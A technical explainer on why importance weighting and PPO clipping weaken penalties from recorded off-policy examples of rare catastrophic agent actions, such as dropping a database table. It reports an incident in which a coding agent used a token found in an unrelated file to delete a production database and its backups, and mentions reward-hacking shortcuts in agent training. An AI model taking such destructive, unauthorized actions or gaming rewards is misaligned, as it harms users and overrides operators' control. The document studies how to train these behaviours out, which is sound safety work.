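# How importance ratios and PPO clipping silence off-policy negative examples

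## Rare catastrophic actions, recorded examples and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent by scoring the outcomes of its actions with a reward signal, then raising the probability of actions that scored well and lowering the probability of those that scored badly. Developers of language models use these methods to train agents that run commands, edit files and operate databases on a user's behalf. Most mistakes these agents make are easy to repair, but a few are catastrophic actions, which do severe or irreversible harm. Deleting a company's live database is one example.

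A competent agent takes catastrophic actions so rarely that it may never take one during training, and an algorithm that learns only from the agent's own behaviour then has nothing to penalize. Trainers can fill this gap with negative examples, which are recorded actions that training should make less likely. The recordings come from another model, an older version of the same model, or a red team (people or programs that try to provoke failures). Researchers call such data off-policy because the model in training did not produce it. The standard correction for off-policy data multiplies the penalty on a very unlikely action by a very small number, which removes most of the penalty. Without the correction, the penalty keeps its full size however unlikely the action becomes, and training has no natural stopping point.

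One real deletion became public in April 2026. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) relays the account of Jer Crane, founder of the rental-management company PocketOS. A coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the Cursor editor found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted a live database volume and its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

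A single incident doesn't establish a rate, and developers publish few rates for actions of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though absolute rates remain low. Its figures for harmful text include a forecast of about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. A deletion with a probability of one in a million is 86 times rarer, but a service whose agents face the choice ten million times a day would still see about ten deletions a day.

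### Softmax policies and the policy gradient

Consider a database agent that has to deal with an old table. It has two actions: "archive" moves the table to storage, and "drop" deletes it for good. A policy is a probability distribution over the actions open to an agent in a given situation. When a neural network serves as the policy, its last layer typically produces one raw score per action, the logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

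π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b))

Here z(a) is the logit of action a, and the sum runs over all actions b. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If archive has a logit of 0 and drop has a logit of −13.8, drop has a probability of 0.000001 (written 1e-6) and archive has the remaining 0.999999. When drop is this unlikely, lowering its logit by 1 divides its probability by about 2.7.

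In a language-model agent, "drop" would be a string of tokens, each with its own probability. We treat it as a single action for now to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose archiving earns a reward of 0 and dropping earns −10. The policy drops the table once in a million tries, so its average reward is −0.00001. An action's advantage is how much better or worse it is than what the policy does on average in the same situation, which here is its reward minus this average. Drop has an advantage of −9.99999, or about −10. Archive has an advantage of only +0.00001 because the policy archives almost every time, so the average is already close to archive's reward.

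Training changes the policy's parameters so that average reward J rises, and the gradient of J is the direction of steepest increase. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general derivation, which for a single decision takes three steps:

1. Average reward is J = Σ π(a) R(a), where R(a) is the reward of action a, so its gradient is Σ ∇π(a) R(a).
2. The gradient of a logarithm satisfies ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a) / π(a). Substituting it gives ∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a), which is an average over actions drawn from the policy itself.
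3. Subtracting a constant b from every reward changes nothing, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and b Σ ∇π(a) is therefore zero. Choosing the policy's average reward as b turns R(a) into the advantage A(a).

The result is the on-policy policy gradient:

∇J = average, over actions a drawn from π, of A(a) ∇log π(a)

Step 2 makes the method practical because the algorithm does not need to consider every possible action. It lets the agent act, multiplies the advantage of the chosen action by ∇log π of that action, and takes a small step in the resulting direction. The learning rate, here 0.1, sets the size of the step. Murphy describes the basic version of this procedure, usually called REINFORCE.

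For a softmax policy, the component of ∇log π(a) on the logit of the chosen action is 1 − π(a), and its component on the logit of any other action b is −π(b). If the agent drops the table during training, the learning rate times the advantage is 0.1 × −10 = −1, so the drop logit falls by almost exactly 1 and the archive logit rises by the same amount. The probability of drop goes from 1e-6 to about 1.4e-7 in one update. This example updates the logits directly. A real network computes them from weights shared across many situations, so the same gradient changes them by other amounts. On-policy training therefore effectively reduces the probability of a catastrophic action, provided that the agent takes the action during training.

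### Why sampling misses the action

If the probability of a drop is 1e-6, a trainer needs about 693,000 samples of this decision for an even chance of seeing a single drop, and about three million for a 95% chance. Each sampled archive pushes the drop logit down, because the two probabilities must sum to 1, but with these numbers the push is only 1e-12, a trillionth of the step that a single drop would produce.

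Training runs for tool-using agents are much smaller than that. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2,353 prompts with eight sampled runs per prompt and three passes through the data, or 56,472 runs in total. If a particular action had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each run, there would be about a 5% chance of it occurring at all during training. Their method cut an average risk score for the open model Qwen3-8B from 52.7% to 15.9%, but the failures it targeted were common. Two thousand of the prompts were harmful by design, and the untrained model behaved badly often enough to provide many examples. Testing before release has the same limit. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity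 misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A comparison of that size can rank two models on failures that occur dozens of times, but it would probably record no instance of an action that occurs once in a million tasks.

The same problem affects good behaviour that the policy never samples. *RUBAS* used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that scores each sampled run against the other runs for the same prompt. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applied GRPO to agents in small grid puzzles. The models immediately settled on a locally rewarding shortcut and never sampled the safe route, so GRPO had no safe run to reinforce. Increasing model size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters did not help.

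Sometimes trainers know what triggers the bad action and can make the trigger common in training. OpenAI had observed that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions when they encountered edits by the user. It added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during training, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). All the data stayed on-policy. This approach works only if trainers know the trigger and the model then misbehaves often enough for the reward to make a difference. Otherwise, examples of the action have to come from outside the model's own samples.

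Negative examples from outside the policy are easy to make. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, built a set of simulated office and shopping tools and labelled each tool by its effect. They reserved "destructive" for changes that can't be undone because they delete data, reach other people or move money. Their negative examples came from altering correct runs by rule, from checks against stated policies, and from a program that found unnecessary calls. They describe these examples as an offline substitute for reinforcement learning, which would need fresh runs and a live executor. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an optional loss term, weighted per sequence, that pushes the model away from verified failures.

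Such examples do not always help. In Kovalenko and Redchych's experiments, training against the negative examples added nothing to ordinary supervised training on correct ones. That result concerns mistakes a model makes often. The base model made 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends on one test set, so correct demonstrations had many errors to fix. The result is much weaker evidence about an action that the model already avoids 999,999 times in a million.

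### Three policies and the importance ratio

Training on recorded data involves up to three policies. Li (2025) distinguishes them in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, part of the documentation for verl, a software library for training language models with reinforcement learning.

The behaviour policy, μ, is whatever produced the data. The current policy, π, is the model in training, and it changes with every update. The anchor policy is a frozen reference. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, limits how far each round of training moves the current policy by comparing it with the anchor. Li calls the anchor the "proximal policy". In ordinary on-policy training, the anchor and the behaviour policy are the same copy of the model from the start of the round, so there is no need to distinguish them.

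Li lists reasons why the behaviour policy may differ from the model in training, ranging from harmless to severe. The mildest is running the same weights at a different numerical precision. Old checkpoints differ more, followed by expert demonstrations or data from another model. A recorded catastrophe is further from the current policy than most of these, since trainers include it because the current policy would hardly ever produce it.

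The importance ratio corrects for the mismatch. It is the current policy's probability of an action divided by the behaviour policy's probability of the same action:

ρ(a) = π(a) / μ(a)

The average of any quantity f under π is Σ π(a) f(a), which equals Σ μ(a) ρ(a) f(a), an average under μ with each term multiplied by its ratio. A trainer can therefore draw actions from μ, weight each one by ρ, and still get the policy gradient for π on average. Murphy adds the condition that μ must give some probability to every action π might take. In *Reinforcement Learning* he also restricts the treatment to policies that are not too different, so that the ratio stays bounded. This prevents ratios that are too large, but the problem with a rare catastrophic action is that its ratio is close to zero, which satisfies any upper bound.

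Now let the recordings come from a careless model that drops the table half the time.

| | Archive | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the current policy π | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |
| Probability under the behaviour policy μ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward | 0 | −10 |
| Advantage | +0.00001 | −10 |
| Importance ratio π/μ | about 2 | 0.000002 |

Half the recorded decisions are now drops, so examples are no longer scarce, but the ratio for each drop is still only 2e-6. A red team that drops the table every time (μ = 1) gives a similarly small ratio, 1e-6. The ratio would be near 1 only if the behaviour policy were nearly as cautious as the current one. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) describes the same pattern for good examples. When a model trains on an expert's recorded reasoning, its own probability of producing that reasoning is usually small, especially early in training,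 so the weight is small too.

The choice of anchor determines whether the small number appears in PPO's ratio or in a separate weight. In what Li calls bypass mode, the anchor is the behaviour policy, and PPO's ratio for drop is 2e-6 from the start. In decoupled mode, the anchor is a fresh copy of the current policy, so PPO's ratio starts at 1 and the separate weight, the anchor's probability divided by the behaviour policy's, is 2e-6. The product of ratio and weight is initially the same, but PPO's limits affect the two modes differently.

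### A penalty that vanishes and an update that blows up

*VESPO* (2026) treats the importance weight as a factor that sets how much each sample contributes to the gradient update. For one recorded drop, the correctly weighted change to the drop logit is the learning rate times the ratio times the advantage, or 0.1 × 0.000002 × −10 = −0.000002. Lowering the logit by one point would therefore take about 500,000 recorded drops. Other common safeguards do not restore the penalty. PPO's clipping rule can reduce it to zero, and V-trace, which caps large ratios, leaves one this small unchanged. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) relies on this shrinkage to phase out negative examples as the model unlearns them. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether one in a million is rare enough for the action in question.

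The obvious fix is to leave out the ratio. Each recorded drop then lowers the drop logit by 1, as an on-policy drop would. The factor 1 − π(drop) approaches 1 as the action becomes rarer, so the updates don't shrink. A hundred recorded drops would lower the drop logit by 100 and raise the archive logit by 100, leaving the probability of drop at about 10 to the power −93. This does no harm when the two logits are independent parameters. In a neural network, the same weights also produce every other output, so endlessly pushing one output down can damage the rest. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* argues that any fixed minimum weight on negative examples, however small, must eventually make the model degenerate.

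A collapse in the RUBAS experiments may be related. Loye and colleagues included direct preference optimization (DPO) as a comparison method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and took the rejected responses from Qwen3-8B. When they trained the larger Qwen3-14B this way, its score on a function-calling benchmark fell from 85.3 to 0.2, and the failure persisted across three training seeds. The recorded negatives are only one possible cause, however. DPO contrasts two responses rather than simply pushing one down, and on a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, training also collapsed under two reward schemes that used only on-policy data.

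## Why a correct importance weight gives almost no gradient

Importance weighting gives a recorded drop almost no penalty, even when every number in the calculation is right. This is because training raises average reward, and an action that almost never happens barely affects that average, so making it even rarer gains almost nothing.

### Probability times advantage

A trainer who samples from the behaviour policy meets a drop with probability μ(drop). Each drop carries the weight π(drop)/μ(drop) and the advantage A(drop). The average push on the drop logit is the product of the three:

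μ(drop) × π(drop)/μ(drop) × A(drop) = π(drop) × A(drop) = 0.000001 × −10 = −0.00001

The behaviour policy's probability cancels, so the push is the same whichever policy supplied the data.

| Source of the data | Share of drops | Importance ratio | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless model | 0.5 | 0.000002 | −0.00001 |
| Red team that always drops | 1 | 0.000001 | −0.00001 |
| Current policy | 0.000001 | 1 | −0.00001 |

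Recordings from the careless model do make training steadier. On-policy, nearly all of the gradient comes from the one decision in a million that is a drop, while the recordings spread it over half of the decisions. The average gradient is the same, but its random scatter is about a thousand times smaller with the recordings.

An algorithm can also avoid sampling by summing over every action. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) analyses this case. For a single decision, the derivative of average reward with respect to an action's logit is exactly π(a)A(a), where A(a) is that action's reward minus the average reward. In the example, the drop's own term contributes −0.00000999998. Archive contributes another −0.00000000001, because raising the probability of archive lowers that of drop. The total is −0.00000999999, or about −0.00001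 again, so even an algorithm that knew both rewards exactly would get an equally small gradient.

The average reward gives a quick check. It starts at −0.00001, and lowering the drop logit by 1 raises it to about −0.0000037, a gain of about 0.0000063. Removing the action completely would gain only 0.00001.

Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, reaches a similar diagnosis for recommender systems, which choose among up to a million items. Researchers in that field have refined importance weighting in many ways to estimate a policy's average reward more accurately. Aouali argues that better estimates don't solve the problem, because the estimated reward is still linear in the policy's probabilities, and such an objective is hard to optimize with a softmax policy. He shows that gradient ascent can stall for a number of updates proportional to the number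 of available actions. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) proves a stall of this kind for a single decision with a linear softmax policy.

Aouali's alternative replaces π(a) with log π(a) and multiplies it by a positive weight that depends on the reward. The derivative of a logarithm has no factor of π(a), so the gradient no longer shrinks with the probability. This objective estimates average reward poorly but produced better policies in his experiments. He is trying to find good actions, though, and his guarantee that the objective is well behaved requires positive weights. A negative example needs a negative weight, and the objective then improves without limit as the action's probability approaches zero.

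### How fast the probability falls

With correct weighting, each update shrinks as the action becomes rarer, so progress slows. Let p be the current probability of drop. Each update lowers the drop logit by 0.1 × 10 × p = p and raises the archive logit by the same amount, so the gap between them widens by 2p.

The odds of archive against drop equal e raised to this gap, so widening it by 2p multiplies the odds by about 1 + 2p. For a rare action, the odds are almost the same as 1/p, and multiplying 1/p by 1 + 2p adds 2. Each update therefore raises 1/p by about 2, however small p already is. Lowering p from 1e-6 to 1e-7 raises 1/p from one million to ten million, which takes about 4.5 million updates.

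If half the recorded decisions are drops, the average update without the weight lowers the drop logit by 0.5 and raises the archive logit by 0.5. This widens the gap between them by 1, which divides p by about 2.7. Reducing p tenfold therefore takes about 2.3 updates from any starting point.

| Fall in the probability of drop | Updates with the correct weight | Updates with no weight |
|---|---|---|
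| 1e-2 to 1e-3 | about 450 | 2.3 |
| 1e-4 to 1e-5 | 45,000 | 2.3 |
| 1e-6 to 1e-7 | 4.5 million | 2.3 |
| 1e-7 to 1e-8 | 45 million | 2.3 |

A larger batch makes each update less noisy but no bigger on average. A learning rate ten times higher would cut the weighted counts tenfold, but it would also enlarge every other update in the run.

Mei and colleagues prove that this slowness is general. For rewards between 0 and 1 and learning rates up to 1, the gap between the policy's average reward and the best possible one can't shrink faster than a constant divided by the number of updates. In their example, three actions are worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the starting policy gave the best action a probability of 5% and the second-best 1%, it was close to the optimum after 100 updates. It needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action when those two probabilities were swapped.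 Both runs used exact gradients, so sampling error didn't cause the delay.

In their analysis, an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out, speeds up convergence. But the guaranteed rate depends on the probability of the least likely action, which here is the catastrophic one. The bonus also makes the policy converge to different probabilities, proportional to exp(reward/temperature), where the temperature sets the strength of the bonus. With rewards of 0 and −10 and a temperature of 1, drop ends up with a probability of 4.5e-5. An agent that started at 1e-6 would become about 45 times as likely to delete the table.

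*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2022) studies the same weakness when a policy has to unlearn an action it almost always takes. Suppose the agent drops the table 99.9999% of the time. Its average reward is then about −10, so the advantage of dropping the table is only −0.00001 and the push is again about −0.00001. The push is small here because the advantage is small, whereas for a rare drop it is small because the probability is small.

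If n policy-gradient updates have favoured one of two actions, reversing them provably takes at least n updates in the opposite direction. If the learning rate decays with the square root of the number of updates, reversing them takes roughly 3n. The cross-entropy update instead raises the log-probability of whichever action currently has the highest estimated value. With a learning rate of 1, it can undo a million updates in at most 16.

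The cross-entropy update doesn't help with a rare action, because it lowers the logit of a non-best action by the learning rate times that action's current probability. For drop this is 0.1 × 0.000001 = 0.0000001, a tenth of the policy-gradient step, because the update doesn't depend on how bad the action is. It also requires a sum over all actions and can reduce the policy's average reward. Laroche and Tachet des Combes modify the update to prevent that reduction, but with two actions their version gives the same push on drop.

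Laroche and Tachet des Combes ran their experiments in small simulated environments without neural networks. In one, the agent could leave a chain of states early for a modest reward or walk to the end for a larger one. Cross-entropy updates learned to walk to the end much faster than policy-gradient updates did. In randomly generated environments with noisy outcomes, the action that looked best kept changing, so policy-gradient updates did better unless half the updates used exploratory data. The paper also describes a thought experiment in which the number of steps that policy-gradient updates need doubles with each extra decision in a sequence, though they say it exaggerates the problem.

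### What the weight protects against

The unweighted update is about two million times faster at lowering a probability from 1e-6 to 1e-7, but what the policy learns then depends on the source of the data. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-action example to show that unweighted training can settle on an inferior action.

Suppose the database agent can also rename the table, which breaks a few queries and earns −1. The recordings contain 10% archives, 60% renames and 30% drops, so their average reward is −3.6. If the trainer measures advantage against that average, as group-relative methods do, the expected push on each logit is the action's share of the data times its advantage. The push is +0.36 for archive, +1.56 for rename and −1.92 for drop. These values stay the same as the policy changes, so the policy learns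 to avoid drops but ends up renaming almost every time, although archiving is better.

With importance weights, the average gradient on each action depends on the current policy's probabilities and rewards, not on the mix of recordings. In practice, this holds only with enough data, because some weights can be very large.

### When the ratio is too large

In the example so far, the behaviour policy often takes an action that the current policy rarely takes. In the reverse case, the recordings might come from a cautious old checkpoint that drops the table once in a million tries, while the current policy has drifted to a probability of 0.01. The ratio is then 0.01/0.000001 = 10,000. Most batches would contain no drop, but a single recorded drop would lower the drop logit by nearly 10,000 points in one update, so almost no individual update would resemble the average, even though the average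 is still correct.

The usual measure of this problem is the second moment of the weights, which is their average square under the behaviour policy. For two actions it is

Σ π(a)²/μ(a) = 0.01²/0.000001 + 0.99²/0.999999 ≈ 100 + 0.98 ≈ 101

The average squared weight, or second moment, equals 1 when the policies match. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, note that it equals one plus the chi-square divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The effective sample size, as a fraction of the data, is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. The weights average 1, so the fraction here is about 1/101, and ten thousand recorded decisions give a gradient about as reliable as one from 99 on-policy decisions. The second moment can even be infinite when actions are continuous. Paczolay, Papini and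 colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, give an example with bell-curve policies, in which this happens when the current policy's spread is at least 1.41 times the behaviour policy's.

Importance weights can be far more uneven in real data. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) used records from a large patient registry to evaluate a learned policy for treating stroke patients with blood-thinning drugs. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10^14. The 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21%, while the minimum commonly used for a reliable estimate is 10%.

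Language-model training runs into the problem even when the behaviour policy is a recent copy of the same model, which is closer to the current policy than a red team's recordings are. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained small Qwen3 models for 40 steps on an arithmetic puzzle, using data generated by a frozen copy of the starting model. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, importance weighting kept training close to an on-policy run until step 11, when the effective sample size fell below one half. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, accuracy finished at 20.9% with weights, against 46.5% for on-policy training. Without weights it finished at 0.2%, below the untrained model's 8.2%. The weights were capped at 2, so the experiment doesn't show what the exact ratio would have done.

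According to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), this variance is the main practical difficulty with importance sampling, and systems commonly control it by clipping, truncating or masking extreme weights, which adds some bias. Paczolay and colleagues instead use defensive importance sampling, which mixes data from the current policy into the recordings and computes the weight against the mixture. If a tenth of the data came from the current policy, the ratio of 10,000 above would fall to about 10. Both approaches address weights that are too large. The recorded drop has a ratio of 0.000002, so a cap on large weights doesn't affect it, and defensive sampling leaves the average push at probability times advantage.

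Effective sample size is also unreliable for detecting vanishing penalties, because it measures only how uneven the weights are. If every record is a red-team drop with a weight of 0.000001, the weights are all equal and the effective sample size is 100%. It can also miss large weights. In the example with the cautious checkpoint, about 99% of batches of 10,000 decisions would contain no drop and have an effective sample size of 100%. A batch with one drop would have an effective sample size of about 4 out of 10,000.

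This matters for methods that use the effective sample size to adjust training. Fakoor and colleagues use an objective called P3O, which caps each weight at the batch's effective sample size and adds a term that pulls the current policy towards the behaviour policy, more strongly as the effective sample size falls. They adapted it from earlier work on games and continuous control to language models that learn from stale or slightly mismatched copies of themselves. With recordings from the careless model, the effective sample size is 50%, so the cap doesn't change the tiny weight on drops, but the added term pulls the current policy towards a model that drops the table half the time. A trainer who used P3O on recorded catastrophes would have to remove that term for those recordings.

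### Whether the small push is the right one

There is a serious argument for leaving the penalty tiny. The trainer chose to maximize average reward, and with correct importance weights the gradient emphasizes each mistake in proportion to how much fixing it would raise that average. Suppose the agent also makes an ordinary mistake 1% of the time, and each one lowers the reward by 1. That mistake loses 0.01 per decision on average, a thousand times as much as the drop. Inflating the penalty on drops shifts training away from the larger loss and risks damaging the model to fix something it almost never does.

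A deployed service that makes 100 million such decisions, each with a 1e-6 probability of deletion, should expect 100 deletions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models handle billions, so testing gives little warning of this. Scale doesn't refute the argument by itself, because the same 100 million decisions would include a million ordinary mistakes. But it does make clear that a penalty of −10 treats one deleted database as equal to ten ordinary mistakes. If the operator can accept at most one deletion in 100 million decisions, the probability has to fall to 1e-8, which would take about 50 million updates with correct weighting.

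The argument is also weaker if 1e-6 is an average over very different situations. The agent might drop the table 1% of the time in one situation out of 10,000, perhaps when a migration script has failed, and almost never elsewhere. The overall rate is still 1e-6, but the push in that situation is 0.01 × −9.9, or about −0.1, which is 10,000 times stronger than if the rate were 1e-6 everywhere. Jones and colleagues found that risk is often concentrated this way, in the queries most likely to produce the behaviour.

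Here the correct weight works, provided that training includes the dangerous situation. In Mei and colleagues' formula, the gradient is also proportional to how often training visits a state, so a state that training never visits gets no gradient. Trainers can legitimately show the agent failed migrations more often than users would, because this changes the mix of situations but not the importance ratio for each action. About 450 updates in that situation would then cut the probability from 1% to 0.1%. Finding the situation is the hard part, and a low average rate doesn't help locate it.

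The argument depends most on the size of the penalty. If losing a production database is 100,000 times worse than an ordinary mistake, the reward should be −100,000, and the correct push is −0.1 even at a probability of 1e-6. If the gradient is still tiny, that reflects a badly chosen reward more than the actual risk. For irreversible harm, where an operator cares about the chance that it happens at all, average reward may be the wrong objective however large the penalty.

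Raising the penalty from −10 to −10,000 makes each weighted update a thousand times larger. The fall from 1e-6 to 1e-7 then takes 4,500 updates, but the next tenfold reduction still takes ten times as many. The larger penalty also makes recorded examples more useful, because a rare drop sampled on-policy would lower the logit by 1,000 points at once, whereas each recorded drop from the careless model would lower it by a manageable 0.002.

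A large penalty also magnifies labelling errors. Suppose an automatic checker wrongly marks a harmless action as catastrophic, and the agent takes that action 1% of the time. The push against it is then about 10,000 times stronger than the push against the real drop, so the agent would quickly stop doing something useful.

Some training methods discard the size of the penalty. GRPO, as Fakoor and colleagues describe it, subtracts a group's average reward from each run's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight runs earn 0 and one drops the table, the advantage of the run that drops it is −2.47 whether the penalty is −10 or −10,000. Once PPO's clipping rule has set an example's gradient to zero, the penalty has no effect, however large it is.

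## What PPO's clipping does to a negative example with a tiny ratio

The correct importance weight reduces the strength of a recorded drop's push on the drop logit from 10 to 0.00002. PPO can remove that small push too, depending on which policy is the anchor, the denominator of PPO's ratio. Some variants of PPO even turn the penalty into a reward.

### The clipped objective and its gradient

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO so that trainers could take several gradient steps on each batch of data. Repeated steps on the ratio times the advantage can change the policy drastically, so PPO removes the benefit of moving the ratio too far. For a single example it maximizes

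L = min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here r is the current policy's probability of the action divided by the anchor's, A is the advantage, and ε is a small constant. With the suggested ε of 0.2, the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2.

The anchor is frozen, so the gradient of r is r∇log π(a). The gradient of L is therefore r × A × ∇log π(a) where L equals r × A, and zero where L equals a constant times A.

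| Advantage | Ratio | Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.2 or less | r × A | r × A × ∇log π |
| Positive | above 1.2 | 1.2 × A | 0 |
| Negative | 0.8 or more | r × A | r × A × ∇log π |
| Negative | below 0.8 | 0.8 × A | 0 |

In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) derive the same cases for language models. For a recorded drop with a ratio of 0.000002 and an advantage of −10, the unclipped term is −0.00002 and the clipped term is −8. PPO takes the smaller term, −8, which is constant, so the gradient is exactly zero. A recorded good action with the same ratio would still get a tiny push, because PPO clips positive advantages only from above.

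This rule suits the data it was designed for. In ordinary PPO the anchor generated the data, so the ratio starts at 1 and falls to 0.8 only when training has cut the action's probability by a fifth. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes such an action as already substantially less likely under the current policy. Stopping there keeps repeated steps on one batch from changing the policy too much. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same objective without any limit averaged −0.39.

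A ratio of 0.000002 can also arise before any training on the example, because another model generated it. Clipping makes the gradient zero in both cases.

The table below shows three setups applied to the careless model's recordings, half of which are drops. The last column gives the cost of lowering a drop's probability from 1e-6 to 1e-7.

| Anchor | Extra weight | Ratio at the start | Push from one recorded drop | Cost of a tenfold reduction |
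|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless model | none | 0.000002 | 0 | no progress |
| Copy of the current policy | none | 1 | −10 | about 10 refreshes of the anchor |
| Copy of the current policy | 0.000002 | 1 | −0.00002 | about 4.5 million updates |

### The recording model as anchor

A trainer can easily end up with the careless model as the anchor. *BAPO* (2025) gives the PPO-like objective that mainstream language-model training uses, and its denominator is the policy that generated the data. This denominator works for the model's own samples. But if a trainer adds the careless model's recordings to the same data, with the probabilities that model gave them, the careless model becomes the anchor for those examples. This is the bypass mode that Li describes.

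Every recorded drop then has zero gradient from the first step. So does every recorded archive, because its advantage is slightly positive and its ratio is about 2, above the clipping limit of 1.2. Training on any number of these recordings would not change the policy.

Clipping can also remove the penalty for common actions. The careless model drops the table half the time, so the ratio is below 0.8 whenever the current policy drops it less than 40% of the time. A policy below that threshold gets no penalty from these recordings. If the recordings came from a red team that always drops the table, the threshold would be 80%.

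Clipping therefore also removes the penalty in cases where correct importance weighting works well. In the earlier failed-migration example, the agent drops the table 1% of the time, so its ratio against the careless model is 0.02 and the gradient from that example is zero.

A zero gradient doesn't hold the probability still, because examples share the network's weights. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) prove in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that updates from other examples can push a clipped ratio further outside the range. The condition for this held for 25% to 45% of samples across their benchmark tasks. On almost all the tasks they saw ratios above 4, far past the clipping limit of 1.2. For a recorded drop, a rise in probability is more worrying. If training on another task raised the probability of a drop from 1e-6 to 10%, the recordings would contribute no gradient to lower it.

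### A copy of the current policy as anchor

Suppose instead that the trainer uses a fresh copy of the current policy as the anchor and doesn't correct for the recording's source. The ratio starts at 1, and each recorded drop pushes with the full strength of 10 until the ratio reaches 0.8. Schulman and colleagues' algorithm replaces the anchor with a copy of the latest policy after each round of updates, which resets the ratio to 1 and restarts the push.

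If each round stops at the boundary, every refresh multiplies the probability by 0.8. Ten refreshes multiply it by 0.107, so reducing it tenfold takes slightly more than ten refreshes. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch containing only recorded drops, each round needs about 13 steps to reach the boundary.

Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021) point out in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse* that clipping has no effect at the beginning of a round, so a large first step can move the ratio far outside the clipping range. In one recorded case with the earlier learning rate of 0.1, a single step lowered the ratio from 1 to 0.14.

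If the trainer makes only one update per batch, clipping has no effect, because the ratio is always 1 when PPO computes the gradient. Zhang and colleagues tested this setting by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model improved at first, but then training collapsed. With two updates per batch, where clipping can act, training remained stable. The experiment used the model's own samples, not recorded negatives.

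Clipping also limits how fast the probability falls, but not how far. A thousand refreshes that each multiply the probability by 0.8 would lower it by about 97 orders of magnitude. A trainer who uses this set-up needs another rule for when to stop.

Leaving out the correction also biases the gradient, by an amount that depends on how different the two policies are. In another Countdown experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that removing the ratio as a multiplier of the gradient had almost no effect on stability if they kept PPO's clipping, but that keeping the multiplier and removing the clipping made training unstable. They present this as an empirical finding for a small number of updates per batch, when the ratio stays near 1. Their formula for the bias is the average, over the recorded data, of (1 − r) × A × ∇log π. For the careless model's drops, where r is the current policy's probability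 divided by the careless model's, this comes to about −5 on the drop logit, while the correct push is −0.00001, so almost the whole push is bias. A trainer may want that bias for a verified deletion, but would not want it for every action in the recordings.

### Decoupled PPO

Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, proposed the arrangement that Li calls decoupled mode. Their objective for one example is

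(anchor's probability / behaviour policy's probability) × min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

with r measured against the anchor. With a fresh copy of the current policy as anchor, the factor in front is again 0.000002 for a recorded drop. Clipping no longer sets the gradient to zero, but the push is back to −0.00002.

The clip range then has no effect on this example. The ratio would fall to 0.8 only after about 125,000 updates without an anchor refresh, and trainers refresh the anchor far more often than that. Decoupled PPO therefore progresses as slowly as correct importance weighting.

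Hilton and colleagues compared the choices on the 16 video games of the Procgen benchmark, using data the agent had generated several rounds earlier.

- With a recent policy as anchor and no correction, training became highly unstable when the data was even slightly stale.
- With the behaviour policy as anchor, learning was slower than necessary on slightly stale data, though the extra stability helped when the data was very old.
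- The decoupled objective lost little performance until the data was about eight rounds old, or more than 500,000 game steps.

These results support decoupled PPO for an agent's own old data. They provide less evidence about recorded catastrophes, because the experiments measured average score, which very rare actions hardly affect. The instability without the correction is still a reason for caution about applying the uncorrected objective to whole recordings instead of only to the catastrophic actions in them.

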